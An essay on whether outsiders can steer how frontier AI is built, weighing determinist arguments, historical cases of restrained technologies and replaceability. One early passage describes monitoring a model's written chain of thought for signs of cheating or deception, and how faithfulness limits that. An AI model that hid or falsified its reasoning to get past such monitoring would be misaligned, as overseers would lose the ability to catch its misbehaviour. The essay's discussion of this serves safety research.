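# Whether indirect efforts to steer AI development work

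## What it means to steer AI development indirectly

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their managers and owners decide what to build, and governments can constrain them by law. Other people try to influence these decisions without having authority over them. They include academics who hope a company will adopt their methods, funders who pay for the research, advisers, campaigners, and employees who took the job partly to argue from inside. Many of them work in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse, or a system's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend.

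Steering AI development here means trying to change which AI systems developers build and how they build them. It is direct when it works through law or ownership, and indirect when it works through research, norms, advice, hiring, funding or persuasion. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, draws nearly the same distinction. It separates the levers that a company or a state can use itself from the "pathways to influence" by which other people affect whether and how it uses them. For example, an outside researcher can only try to influence the people at a company who decide how to train its next model.

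### Whether, how fast, and in what form

Someone who wants to influence a technology might try to stop it from being built, change when it arrives, or change what it is like. Arguments about AI often shift between these goals. A permanent ban on AI that outperforms humans at everything would determine whether such AI is ever built. A mandatory six-month wait between model generations would change the pace of development. A norm that models should reason in human-readable text would affect only what the models are like, and a developer could adopt it without canceling or postponing anything.

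Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about the first two. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, describes "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and a "tech right" that also wants American dominance. On the other side, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company heads then called for a slowdown.

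Evidence about whether anyone can slow AI development is weak evidence about whether anyone can influence how AI is designed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety, and offers this as a reason why nobody may be able to slow the scaling of AI. Even if that is right, a company that cannot accept a six-month delay may still be free to choose between two designs that take similar time and money to build and perform about equally well. How much freedom it has depends on how much extra time, money or lost performance the safer design involves, which varies from one design choice to the next. Similarly, a campaign that changed one training practice would not prove that anyone could halt the industry.

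The dispute over indirect steering is mainly about the form AI takes, because that can change at one developer at a time. A halt or slowdown achieves little unless nearly every serious developer takes part, which usually requires a law or treaty.

### From an effort to an effect

An attempt at indirect steering depends on a long series of steps. Someone makes an effort, such as writing a paper, that changes an idea, a norm or a person. That change affects a decision at a developer, the decision changes a system, and the changed system has effects that last for some time.

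One hypothetical example is a researcher who wants models' written reasoning to stay readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second program can read those steps and look for signs of cheating or deception. This works only to the extent that the text is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually produces the answer, so the researcher applies for a small grant to study faithfulness. (The funding platform Manifund lists a real project of this kind, at $25,000, titled "What Factors Influence Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness?" The rest of the story is invented.) The study finds that a common training practice makes the written steps less faithful. Engineers at a developer read it and come to think of the practice as sloppy. When their team plans the next model, one of them objects to the practice and the team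 drops it. The new model's reasoning remains useful for monitoring, and the company builds its monitoring tools around that text, which gives later teams a reason not to bring the practice back.

The effort can fail at any stage. Perhaps nobody at the company reads the paper, or the engineers agree with it but lose the argument to a colleague who can show that the practice raises test scores. The team might drop the practice but bring it back a year later, or adopt a new model design that makes the text uninformative for some other reason. A less visible failure is that the company was about to drop the practice anyway, so the researcher changed nothing even though every stage went as hoped.

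Stein-Perlman (2023), in a catalogue of strategic approaches written for the research group AI Impacts, recommends starting with the actors one might affect, then asking what they could do, which of those actions would be good, what their incentives are, and finally how to get them to act better. On this account, a plan is good to the extent that trying to carry it out can be expected to improve important decisions. Good research does not meet this standard if decision-makers don't use it or would have made the same decisions without it.

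### Four factors

The chain becomes a rough estimate when one multiplies four numbers:

value of an attempt = *p* × *s* × *v* × *T*

Here *p* is the chance that the attempt changes a developer's decision, and *s* is the share of that change that would not have happened anyway. *v* is the yearly value of having the changed system instead of the one that would otherwise have existed, and *T* is the number of years the difference lasts. Only *v* can be negative, because a well-meant change can make things worse. Multiplying the four numbers and dividing by the effort gives the attempt's leverage, the size of the change per unit of effort.

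Suppose a project costs $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of changing a company's decision. The change would be worth $40 million a year (on whatever scale one uses to price safety) and last five years, and 30 percent of it would not have happened without the project. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × $40 million × 5, or $6 million, three times the cost. Because the factors are multiplied, one factor near zero makes the whole estimate small. If the 30 percent share falls to 1 percent because several other groups were about to publish the same result, the expected benefit drops to $200,000, even though the paper is as good as before and the company listens just as closely. If the share stays at 30 percent but the company reverses the decision after a month, the expected benefit is $100,000.

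Doubt about the sign of *v* reduces the product almost as much. If there is a 60 percent chance that the change is worth $40 million a year and a 40 percent chance that it does equal harm, the expected yearly value is only $8 million. The product is then $1.2 million, less than the project cost.

Whether the effort was wasted also depends on what else it could have achieved. If the same researchers could have produced $15 million of value by working on vaccines, the $6 million project was a poor use of their time, even though it was worth more than it cost. But an effort isn't a waste just because it will probably fail, and a memo with little chance of success may well be worth writing if it takes an employee only an afternoon.

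The formula is easy to misuse. If a rival would have made the same discovery two years later, one can record that as a smaller *s* or a shorter *T*, but doing both counts the same effect twice. The factors also tend to move together, which multiplying four separately guessed averages will miss. Developers most readily accept changes that demand little of them, and those are often changes they would have made anyway, so a high *p* often comes with a low *s*. A high *p* may also come with a short *T*, because a decision that one good memo can change is also easy to reverse.

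In 2023, Stein-Perlman thought the field still lacked a good account of leverage, and tentatively suggested looking for leverage in the blind spots of important actors, in certain crucial decisions or periods, and in the first few deployments of powerful systems. Blind spots fit the formula well, because *s* is high when a company would not have thought of an option by itself.

### Differential technological development

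The formula doesn't specify which changes of form are worth wanting. One general answer is *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the overall pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently block a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought that people could affect the order in which technologies arrive. With molecular nanotechnology, for example, it would be better to have the defenses before many independent powers have the weapons.

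Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors restated the idea as a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They proposed changing the relative timing of technologies to take advantage of the fact that one can reduce the risk from another. The protective technology might make the risky one safer to operate, defend people against it, or replace it, as low-emission energy replaces coal.

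AI developers now apply the idea to the skills of a single model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. One question it suggests is whether researchers can train a model to get better at defensive security work, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, while improving as little as possible at breaking into systems. The company hypothesizes that some skills help defenders much more than attackers. Where that is false, or where safety work makes a model more powerful or profitable in general (*capability spillover*), speeding up protective work also speeds up dangerous work.

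An economic model suggests that the form of AI development can change without changing its pace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra computing power for safety comes out of the customers' portion, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes out of capability research, they arrive later. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but it also exposes the world to each level of risk for longer. With Gan's baseline numbers, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by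 at most one more percentage point.

Those percentages depend on assumed parameters, and in the model a regulator sets the limits. They aren't evidence that outsiders could persuade a lab to adopt similar limits.

### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese made an informed guess for each organization based on its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The total is probably too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising the figures for past years upward, and inferred that the current count might be short by 50 to 100 percent. Still, Olson (2026) wrote in March 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people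 focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

The money has grown faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The table compares the sum of those entries with two measures of industry spending, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*.

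| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen AI safety funders | about $0.57 billion | about $1.85 billion expected |
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use | at least $1.2 billion in the first half | at least $5.9 billion in the first half |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $376 billion | $497 billion in the first nine months |

In six months, Anthropic alone spent about three times as much on this computing as the thirteen funders expect to give in the whole year. The figures in all three rows are rough. More than half of the 2026 safety figure is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has set aside for catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The four technology companies do not separate spending on AI from spending on their other data centers. Developers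 also fund their own safety research, which the breakdown of Anthropic's computing does not list separately, so the table compares outside money with industry money, not all safety work with all other work. For 2025, Austin Chen's *About me and Manifund* put the ratio of AI development spending to safety spending at roughly a thousand to one.

Governments add a little funding. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has about £66 million a year and its American counterpart has $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

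Philanthropy may soon provide much more money. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropic spending across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) points out the awkward consequence that funding for independent scrutiny of the developers would then rise and fall with their share prices.

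Indirect steering can only work through leverage, because at these ratios nobody is going to outspend the industry.

### The main positions

People disagree mostly about which of the four factors is close to zero or negative. Technological determinists, including the startup Mechanize in a 2025 essay, argue that physical constraints and competition largely set the course of AI regardless of what people choose, so attempts to change it either fail or are soon reversed. Other skeptics accept that individuals change decisions, but argue that someone else would have brought about most of the same changes a little later. A third group thinks the efforts had real effects, some of them bad, because people who set out to make AI safer helped make it more powerful or intensified the race. Defenders answer that a few people make the early choices, and that later developers build on those choices and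 find them hard to reverse, so a small push at the right moment can last. Some people expect indirect steering to work where the safer option puts a developer at little disadvantage, and to fail where it would mean falling behind a competitor.

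## The argument that competition and physical limits fix the course of AI

In October 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate every job in the economy, published a blunt case against trying to steer AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The founders expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses now.

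The phrase "in roughly the same way" is the important part of that claim for indirect steering. Barnett and colleagues reject the hope of influencing what powerful AI will be like, as well as the hope of preventing it. Their example is the choice between AI tools that help people do their jobs and AI agents that take the jobs over, which they call a false choice because agents will be so much more useful that somebody will build them.

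### From the telescope to full automation

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before people could generate it. Barnett and colleagues call this structure of dependencies the tech tree, and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

The argument's main evidence is *multiple discovery*, in which people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered how to make aluminum by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, which is still how the world produces it. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham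 Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing almost the same design. AI seems to fit the pattern. Judging from Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Societies that had no contact also arrived at similar inventions and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out on grids, money, the number zero, monarchs, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

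One objection is that people have refused technologies before. The United States nearly gave up on nuclear power, and no country clones human beings. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to refuse because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce energy. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, they expect every attempt to refuse it to fail.

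They consider AI the extreme case, because machines could in principle do any task. If a cleaner gets a better vacuum, each room still needs a cleaner. A company whose robots clean without help can clean a thousand rooms at once by building a thousand robots. Firms and countries that hold back will fall behind, so the only decision left is whether to speed up the change or wait for someone else to bring it about.

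### How competition limits choice

Barnett and colleagues say little about how economic incentives override so many individual decisions. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a mechanism for this in 2015, when he was an academic. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he described the puzzle behind it. Historians who study one invention closely find people arguing, guessing and choosing, and conclude that things could have gone otherwise, while scholars who study whole centuries find long trends that nobody seems to control. Germany and Japan, for example, returned to their prewar economic paths within a decade of the Second World War.

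Dafoe's answer is selection by economic and military competition. If one group adopts a new technology and becomes richer or better armed, its neighbors have to adopt it too or gradually lose land, customers or capital to that group. As this repeats, most of the societies that remain are ones that adopted such technologies, even if many of their members would have preferred something else. Outright defeat can be rare because people see it coming and adapt beforehand, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash.

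Dafoe's clearest example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and over roughly 200 years the Japanese lost the skill. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannons, and said he would come back with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Britain is a milder case. Local power stations suited its tradition of local control, but by the Second World War they had become too costly, and the country moved toward a national grid.

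Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, make a similar argument about states in general. When competition between countries is stronger, leaders are more willing to adopt policies that speed up the spread of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion.

Critics of determinism often answer that technology merely opens a door. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) takes this metaphor from Roland's 2016 book *War and Technology* and points out that people choose both whether to open the door, by inventing something, and whether to walk through it, by adopting the invention. Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through" the door.

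That retort is convincing only where staying outside is a large disadvantage, because a small one takes a long time to matter. Suppose two AI companies start the same size and one grows by 50 percent a year. If the other uses a safer design that cuts its growth to 48.5 percent, the first company takes about 69 years to become twice as large. If the safer design cuts growth to 20 percent, it takes about three years.

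Real competition can be harsher than this arithmetic. Investors may abandon whichever company looks slightly worse, and managers who expect that will drop even a cheap safety measure long before a rival overtakes them. In that case, the pressure comes partly from what managers believe about competition, and an outsider who can show that the measure is cheap may be able to change their minds.

### Steering a gradual process

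Tobias Baumann was pessimistic about steering for a different reason, which he gave in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to reduce suffering in the long run. He thought advanced AI would more likely resemble an economy, with many systems each becoming superhuman at particular tasks. Much work on AI safety had instead imagined a single superintelligent system, whose makers would either solve the problem of controlling it or fail to. If AI resembles an economy, there is no single agent to control, and influencing its technical development would be hard for the same reason that it was "arguably difficult" to influence industrialization. Baumann doesn't develop the comparison much, but he seems to mean that when progress consists of countless small improvements in many places, no single improvement is worth campaigning over.

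Baumann also expected gradual development to leave less for altruists to do. As companies used AI in more industries, its failures would become expensive. Customers and regulators would then demand safer systems, and companies would pay for most of the safety work themselves.

Baumann was mildly skeptical that technical work on controlling AI is the best way to shape it. Baumann suggested that in a gradual scenario, spreading altruistic values among AI researchers, which is also a form of indirect steering, might be more promising. Baumann also admitted that many experts disagreed about the scenario.

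The comparison with industrialization now looks weaker in one respect. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas many companies built the mills, mines and railways. AI may still spread through the economy as gradually as steam power did, but someone who wants to change how the models themselves work has only a few organizations to persuade. A gradual process also gives people many chances to correct its course, but it gives others just as many chances to undo those corrections.

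### What multiple discovery shows

Barnett and colleagues quote the boldest claim about multiple discovery, from the sociologist Robert Merton, that it is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Part of his reasoning, as the historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes it, is that scientists care intensely about being first, which suggests that they expect others to make the same discovery soon. On this view, a discovery has a single discoverer only because somebody published it before the others could finish. By the same reasoning, someone else would have discovered natural selection if Darwin had not, and Alfred Russel Wallace nearly published it first.

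Long lists of multiple discoveries seem to support Merton, but they don't show how many discoveries had only one discoverer. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter mentions 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented in 1922, and 261 that Merton found in 1961.

When researchers count both, multiples look much rarer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a study by Hill and Stein of structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins. Almost everyone in the field submits new structures to a shared database, typically in confidence until publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had independently worked on the same protein. This had happened with 2.9 percent of proteins. According to Potter, Clancy tentatively estimates that 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries overall are simultaneous, and that there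 is perhaps an 8 percent chance that someone will reinvent a given invention in the next decade.

These low rates don't refute Merton, because publication stops the other teams. But they can be used to estimate how long the others would have needed. If half a year passes between solving a protein and publishing it, and the chance that another team solves it is the same small amount each month, an overlap of 2.9 percent implies an average wait of about 17 years for the second discovery. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. The estimate is crude, though, because it treats all proteins alike, while important problems attract more teams than obscure ones, and few attract more than making AI models more capable.

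Dafoe thinks breakthroughs in AI have a limited time window. Researchers had long known how to train neural networks by gradient descent, a method of adjusting them step by step to reduce their errors, but it had little impact at first because computing power was too expensive. Once computing power is cheap, any PhD student can experiment, and somebody will probably find whatever idea is still missing. This seems right for basic capabilities, to within some years. It may be the best evidence for determinism from the history of AI.

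Even so, a near tie shows that somebody was likely to find the invention, but not which version would spread or who would control it. If Gray's claim had beaten Bell's, Americans would still have had telephones, but Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, might have run them. The two sides spent millions of dollars fighting over this until 1879, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). Aluminum is a better example for the determinists, because Hall and Héroult found the same method, down to the use of cryolite, and inventors have no choice of design when chemistry allows only one cheap process.

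Histories of invention also leave out ideas that nobody pursued. An idea that was feasible for a century but never tried has no inventor or date, so it doesn't appear in lists of how promptly inventions arrive. Penicillin was nearly such an idea. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) recounts that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. People had noticed similar effects many times over thousands of years and had done little about them. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around the start of the period between Fleming's observation and that effort. A determinist who looked only at successful inventions would not expect such a valuable idea to go undeveloped for so long.

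### Societies that did not converge

Hall and Héroult drew on the same body of Western science, as did Bell and Gray, so their matching inventions can't show that people with quite different ideas would have ended up in the same place. The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is meant to show this, but Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that it is wrong about the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues treat as common to separate civilizations. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Carts would have been useful, since the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain the absence of carts by the lack of suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts by hand, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded goods onto their backs instead.

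The pattern has other gaps. In the second century BC, Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders forgot how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

In *No True Scotland*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues against dismissing these cases as irrelevant because they are premodern, as a determinist might. Maas considers several ways of deciding which societies count as properly technological, and finds that none gives a good reason to exclude the societies that don't fit determinism. If a technological society is one that has certain technologies, for example, then it is circular to say that all such societies developed them. If it is one that was heading toward the Industrial Revolution, one first has to know what caused the Industrial Revolution, and historians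 don't agree about that. Maas grants that recent cases are more informative about modern technology, but the older ones still count as some evidence.

These examples show that a society can go without a useful technology for centuries. But they are less reassuring about AI than Drago suggests, because the Aztecs could do without carts for as long as none of their neighbors used them. AI companies compete for the same customers and examine each other's products as soon as they come out, so their situation is more like Japan's after 1853 than before it.

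Drago also makes the more serious charge that nothing could disprove the Mechanize thesis. If a technology comes late or never, Barnett and colleagues can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. They do something like this with cloning, and their explanation is plausible, but they give no way to measure a technology's advantage before knowing whether people gave it up. Researchers could make the thesis testable by first estimating how much people would lose by going without a technology, then checking whether they hold out longer when they would lose less.

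### What people have given up, and for how long

Two collections of historical cases allow a rough version of that check. Grace lists valuable technologies whose progress or use people seem to have slowed a great deal out of concern for safety or ethics. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or chose not to develop, though many still need much more analysis. The table includes four of Grace's cases, Japan's guns, and the failed American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s.

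| Technology | What people gave up, or what a government tried to restrict | For how long | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Cloned children, practically everywhere | About a generation so far | Not for cloning itself, but people have other ways to have children |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different organisms) | Some kinds of experiments | A moratorium in 1974–75, then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments | No close one |
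| Nuclear power | Much of its possible growth | Decades, with no fixed end | Yes: coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power |
| Vaccines against strep A bacteria | Human trials in the United States | From the 1970s to the 2000s | Only in part: antibiotics |
| Firearms in Japan | Making guns | Roughly 200 years | No |
| Strong encryption | Unrestricted use and export | The policy collapsed within five years | No |

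Substitutes clearly help, but several of these restraints lasted without a good one. Japan could give up guns because it was an island and no stronger power came for two centuries. Countries can forgo cloning because its benefits would come so slowly. The biologists' moratorium was short, and rival laboratories were observing it too. In each case people lost little by going without the technology, and having a substitute is only one possible reason for that. Encryption, by contrast, was valuable immediately, and anyone could copy it over the internet. Similarly, when Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, people smuggled the designs out.

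The vaccine case is harder for the determinists to explain. Strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide, yet the American ban on human trials lasted for decades. However, a vaccine gives a country little advantage over its rivals, so the determinists might say the case falls outside their claim.

The recombinant DNA case most closely resembles indirect steering. Researchers organized the moratorium themselves, whereas regulators or rulers imposed many of the other restraints. The guidelines that followed the 1975 Asilomar Conference also let the field go ahead in a different form.

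Even nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues call the true test, are a mixed case. Nobody prevented them from existing, but people did affect how many countries have them and, to some extent, which kinds those countries built. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built.

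All of these lists have limits as evidence. A government may drop a weapon because it is dangerous, or because it is expensive and works badly, and the archives don't always show which. But technologies that nobody built leave few traces, so there may be many more cases than anyone has recorded. Maas doesn't expect AI to be easy to restrain. States have found it easier to abandon projects that promised no profit until they were finished, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked, and AI fits these descriptions poorly.

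Grace seems right to conclude more broadly that people tend to treat any nonzero economic pressure as if it were unlimited. A regulation that fails to stop every dangerous project may still stop some.

### Decisive people and deliberate substitutes

Other critics of the Mechanize essay reply that a few people at a few moments have far more influence than everyone else. They often cite Stanislav Petrov, whom Drago also mentions. In 1983 this Soviet officer judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and so may have prevented a nuclear war. But his decision didn't change the missiles or the faulty warning system, which shows that one person can greatly affect how a technology is used without having any say in its design.

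If small events often redirect history, people may still struggle to steer it, because a deliberate push has to compete with all the accidental ones and its results are harder to predict. Dafoe argues that to choose between two technological paths, somebody must first find two viable ones, when even one viable next step is valuable enough to build a business on. Then they must foresee where each path leads. Dafoe also suspects that people exaggerate how often an early accident, rather than cost or performance, put one technology ahead of another.

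Dafoe still took a job at DeepMind, partly because he believes key individuals matter at pivotal moments and are easier to advise from inside the company. That belief is compatible with the argument above, because an executive can have wide discretion this year even if competition narrowly limits where the industry will be in thirty years.

Drago has a better example in renewable energy. Barnett and colleagues write as if a society either happens to have a substitute or doesn't, but fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and people set out to make one. Governments and investors paid for solar power before it could compete, manufacturers learned to make it more cheaply as they made more of it, and eventually it could compete without their help. So people aren't limited to the options they have today. Steering this way was expensive, however, and depended heavily on public money.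 It also worked with competition instead of against it, because the cleaner technology spread widely once it was cheap.

Drago's examples from AI are less persuasive. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Donors funded OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, expecting no return, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT although most people there doubted it would succeed. Each of these choices may well have made AI arrive sooner, but none shows that a different kind of AI would have arrived without it.

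Drago wants an AI equivalent of solar power, meaning systems that assist people and are good enough to compete with systems that replace them. The proposals include models that learn from one person's knowledge and work only for that person, models cheap enough for small groups to run themselves, and superhuman tools for narrow fields. Drago's company builds models of the first kind. The case rested partly on how badly autonomous agents worked in 2025. That part is weaker now, because agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Drago concedes that both visions are highly speculative.

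Drago also finds it suspicious that Mechanize, whose essay ends with a job advertisement, recruits engineers to bring about something it calls inevitable. But recruiting is consistent with believing that full automation is inevitable, because Barnett and colleagues also think it would be good and that people can make it come sooner.

### Destinations and designs

Despite the image of the stream, Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They also mention that writing emerged on clay in Mesopotamia, on papyrus in Egypt and on bamboo in China, but treat this as a detail. Such details are most of what someone trying to steer a technology can influence.

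The argument holds up for broad outcomes. If AI that can do most human work is feasible and gives its owners a large and quick advantage, some company or country will probably build it, but the date and much of the design remain open. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which someone could in principle have invented before the car, but which drivers waited decades to get. Cars were probably coming either way, but competition in transport didn't require the long delay, because a car does the same job with or without seatbelts. Some of what AI safety researchers ask for, such as models whose reasoning people can read, may also be compatible with competition.

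Autonomy is much harder to steer because it is the source of the competitive advantage. A cleaning robot, for example, is valuable because it works without a human cleaner. People who prefer tools to agents must either find work in which a human adds more value than they cost, or persuade every serious competitor to accept the same disadvantage.

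## How much would have happened anyway

Even when competition doesn't determine a design, a person who changes it may have achieved little, because someone else might have made the same change a year later. *Replaceability* is the degree to which others would have done the same thing.

### Bringing a result forward

Bostrom proposed a way to calculate this in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He argued that a discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would have been, so its value is the value of having that information during the time in between. The chapter opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, proves that its winner could have done something important and didn't. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, expected the joke to anger other mathematicians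 but defended the reasoning behind it.

Suppose a safety technique yields 100 units of value a year and people use it for fifty years, for a total of 5,000 units. If others would have found it two years later, whoever found it first contributed 200 units, because the other 4,800 would have come anyway.

This leaves out decisions that people make only once. Suppose a developer will at some point choose a design that everyone later builds on, and having the technique by then would permanently change that choice. If the better choice is worth 10,000 units, and there is a 10 percent chance that the decision falls within the two years gained, the discoverer can add another 1,000 units of expected value. That is five times the technique's value from ordinary use.

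| When the one-off decision comes | Chance that it falls in the two years gained | Expected value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 200 units |
| At any time in the next 20 years, all equally likely | 10% | 1,200 units |
| At any time in the next 5 years, all equally likely | 40% | 4,200 units |
| Before the discovery, or more than two years after it | 0 | 200 units |

The discovery is equally clever in every row, but most of its value depends on when the decision comes, which the discoverer usually can't control and may not be able to predict.

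A commenter on Haggstrom's post pointed out that Google's early method of ranking web pages relied on a theorem that Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius had proved about ninety years earlier. Proving it fifty years later would have made no difference to Google, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. The commenter meant this as an objection, since nobody in Perron's day could have known when anyone would need the theorem. Haggstrom replied that researchers have to choose their problems somehow, and that a poor estimate of what is urgent is better than none. This seems right, and AI safety researchers are better placed than Perron was, because they can at least ask developers which design choices are coming up.

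Bostrom also concluded that people should postpone some of the eternal questions of philosophy and mathematics and leave them to more capable minds, including future AI. Similarly, the sooner AI systems can do safety research themselves, the less anyone gains by answering a safety question now, unless someone needs the answer before then.

Timing also matters to Baumann's prediction, in the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that companies will pay for most safety work themselves. If advanced AI is far off, its safety may eventually get as much money and talent as climate change does, perhaps after a shock like the launch of Sputnik, in which case today's researchers will mostly have done sooner what others would have done later. If advanced AI arrives unexpectedly soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, so each contribution will matter more, but a paper will also have less time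 to reach a developer and change anything.

Haggstrom noticed that Bostrom's way of counting has a strange consequence. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, a problem in probability theory, on the same day that another group announced a different proof. Suppose that without either group, mathematicians would have waited ten more years, a number Haggstrom made up. By Bostrom's count, each proof was worthless because the other would have appeared anyway, yet together they brought the result forward by ten years.

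The puzzle is smaller if one calculates each team's effect before anybody has finished. Suppose a team working alone would need 20 years on average, with the same small chance of success every month. With two independent teams, the first success would take 10 years on average, so the second team saves 10 years. Nine teams would need about 27 months and ten would need 24, so the tenth saves less than three months, though it still has a one in ten chance of finishing first and getting all the credit. After the fact, the answer depends on whose choice is in question. A funder who paid for both proofs of Parisi's conjecture brought the result forward by ten years, even though neither group did so alone.

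### Jobs and runners-up

If a person hadn't taken a job, the employer would usually have hired someone else. The person's contribution is the difference between their work and the next candidate's, plus the value of whatever that candidate does instead. Suppose a researcher would produce 100 units of value a year in a safety job, and the runner-up would have produced 85. Hiring the researcher adds 15. If the runner-up then finds other safety work and adds 10 there, the total is 25. If the researcher gave up a position elsewhere in which they would have added 20, the net gain is 5.

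*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis on the ethics of career choice, criticizes the habit of considering only the runner-up when estimating what would have happened if someone had not taken a job. The runner-up takes a job that a third person would have had, the third person displaces a fourth, and so on, so in principle one has to follow the whole chain. In practice, the later links probably matter less to someone who cares about AI safety, because a runner-up for a safety job is likely to look for another one, whereas the fourth person may be equally happy in an unrelated field such as advertising.

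80,000 Hours had promoted this reasoning, but its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns against concluding, as people sometimes do, that a job does no good if someone else would have taken it. An employer may leave a post empty if the first choice declines, the best candidate may be much better than the second, and the displaced candidate is free to do something else useful. The article advises applicants to ask employers what they would do if they couldn't hire them.

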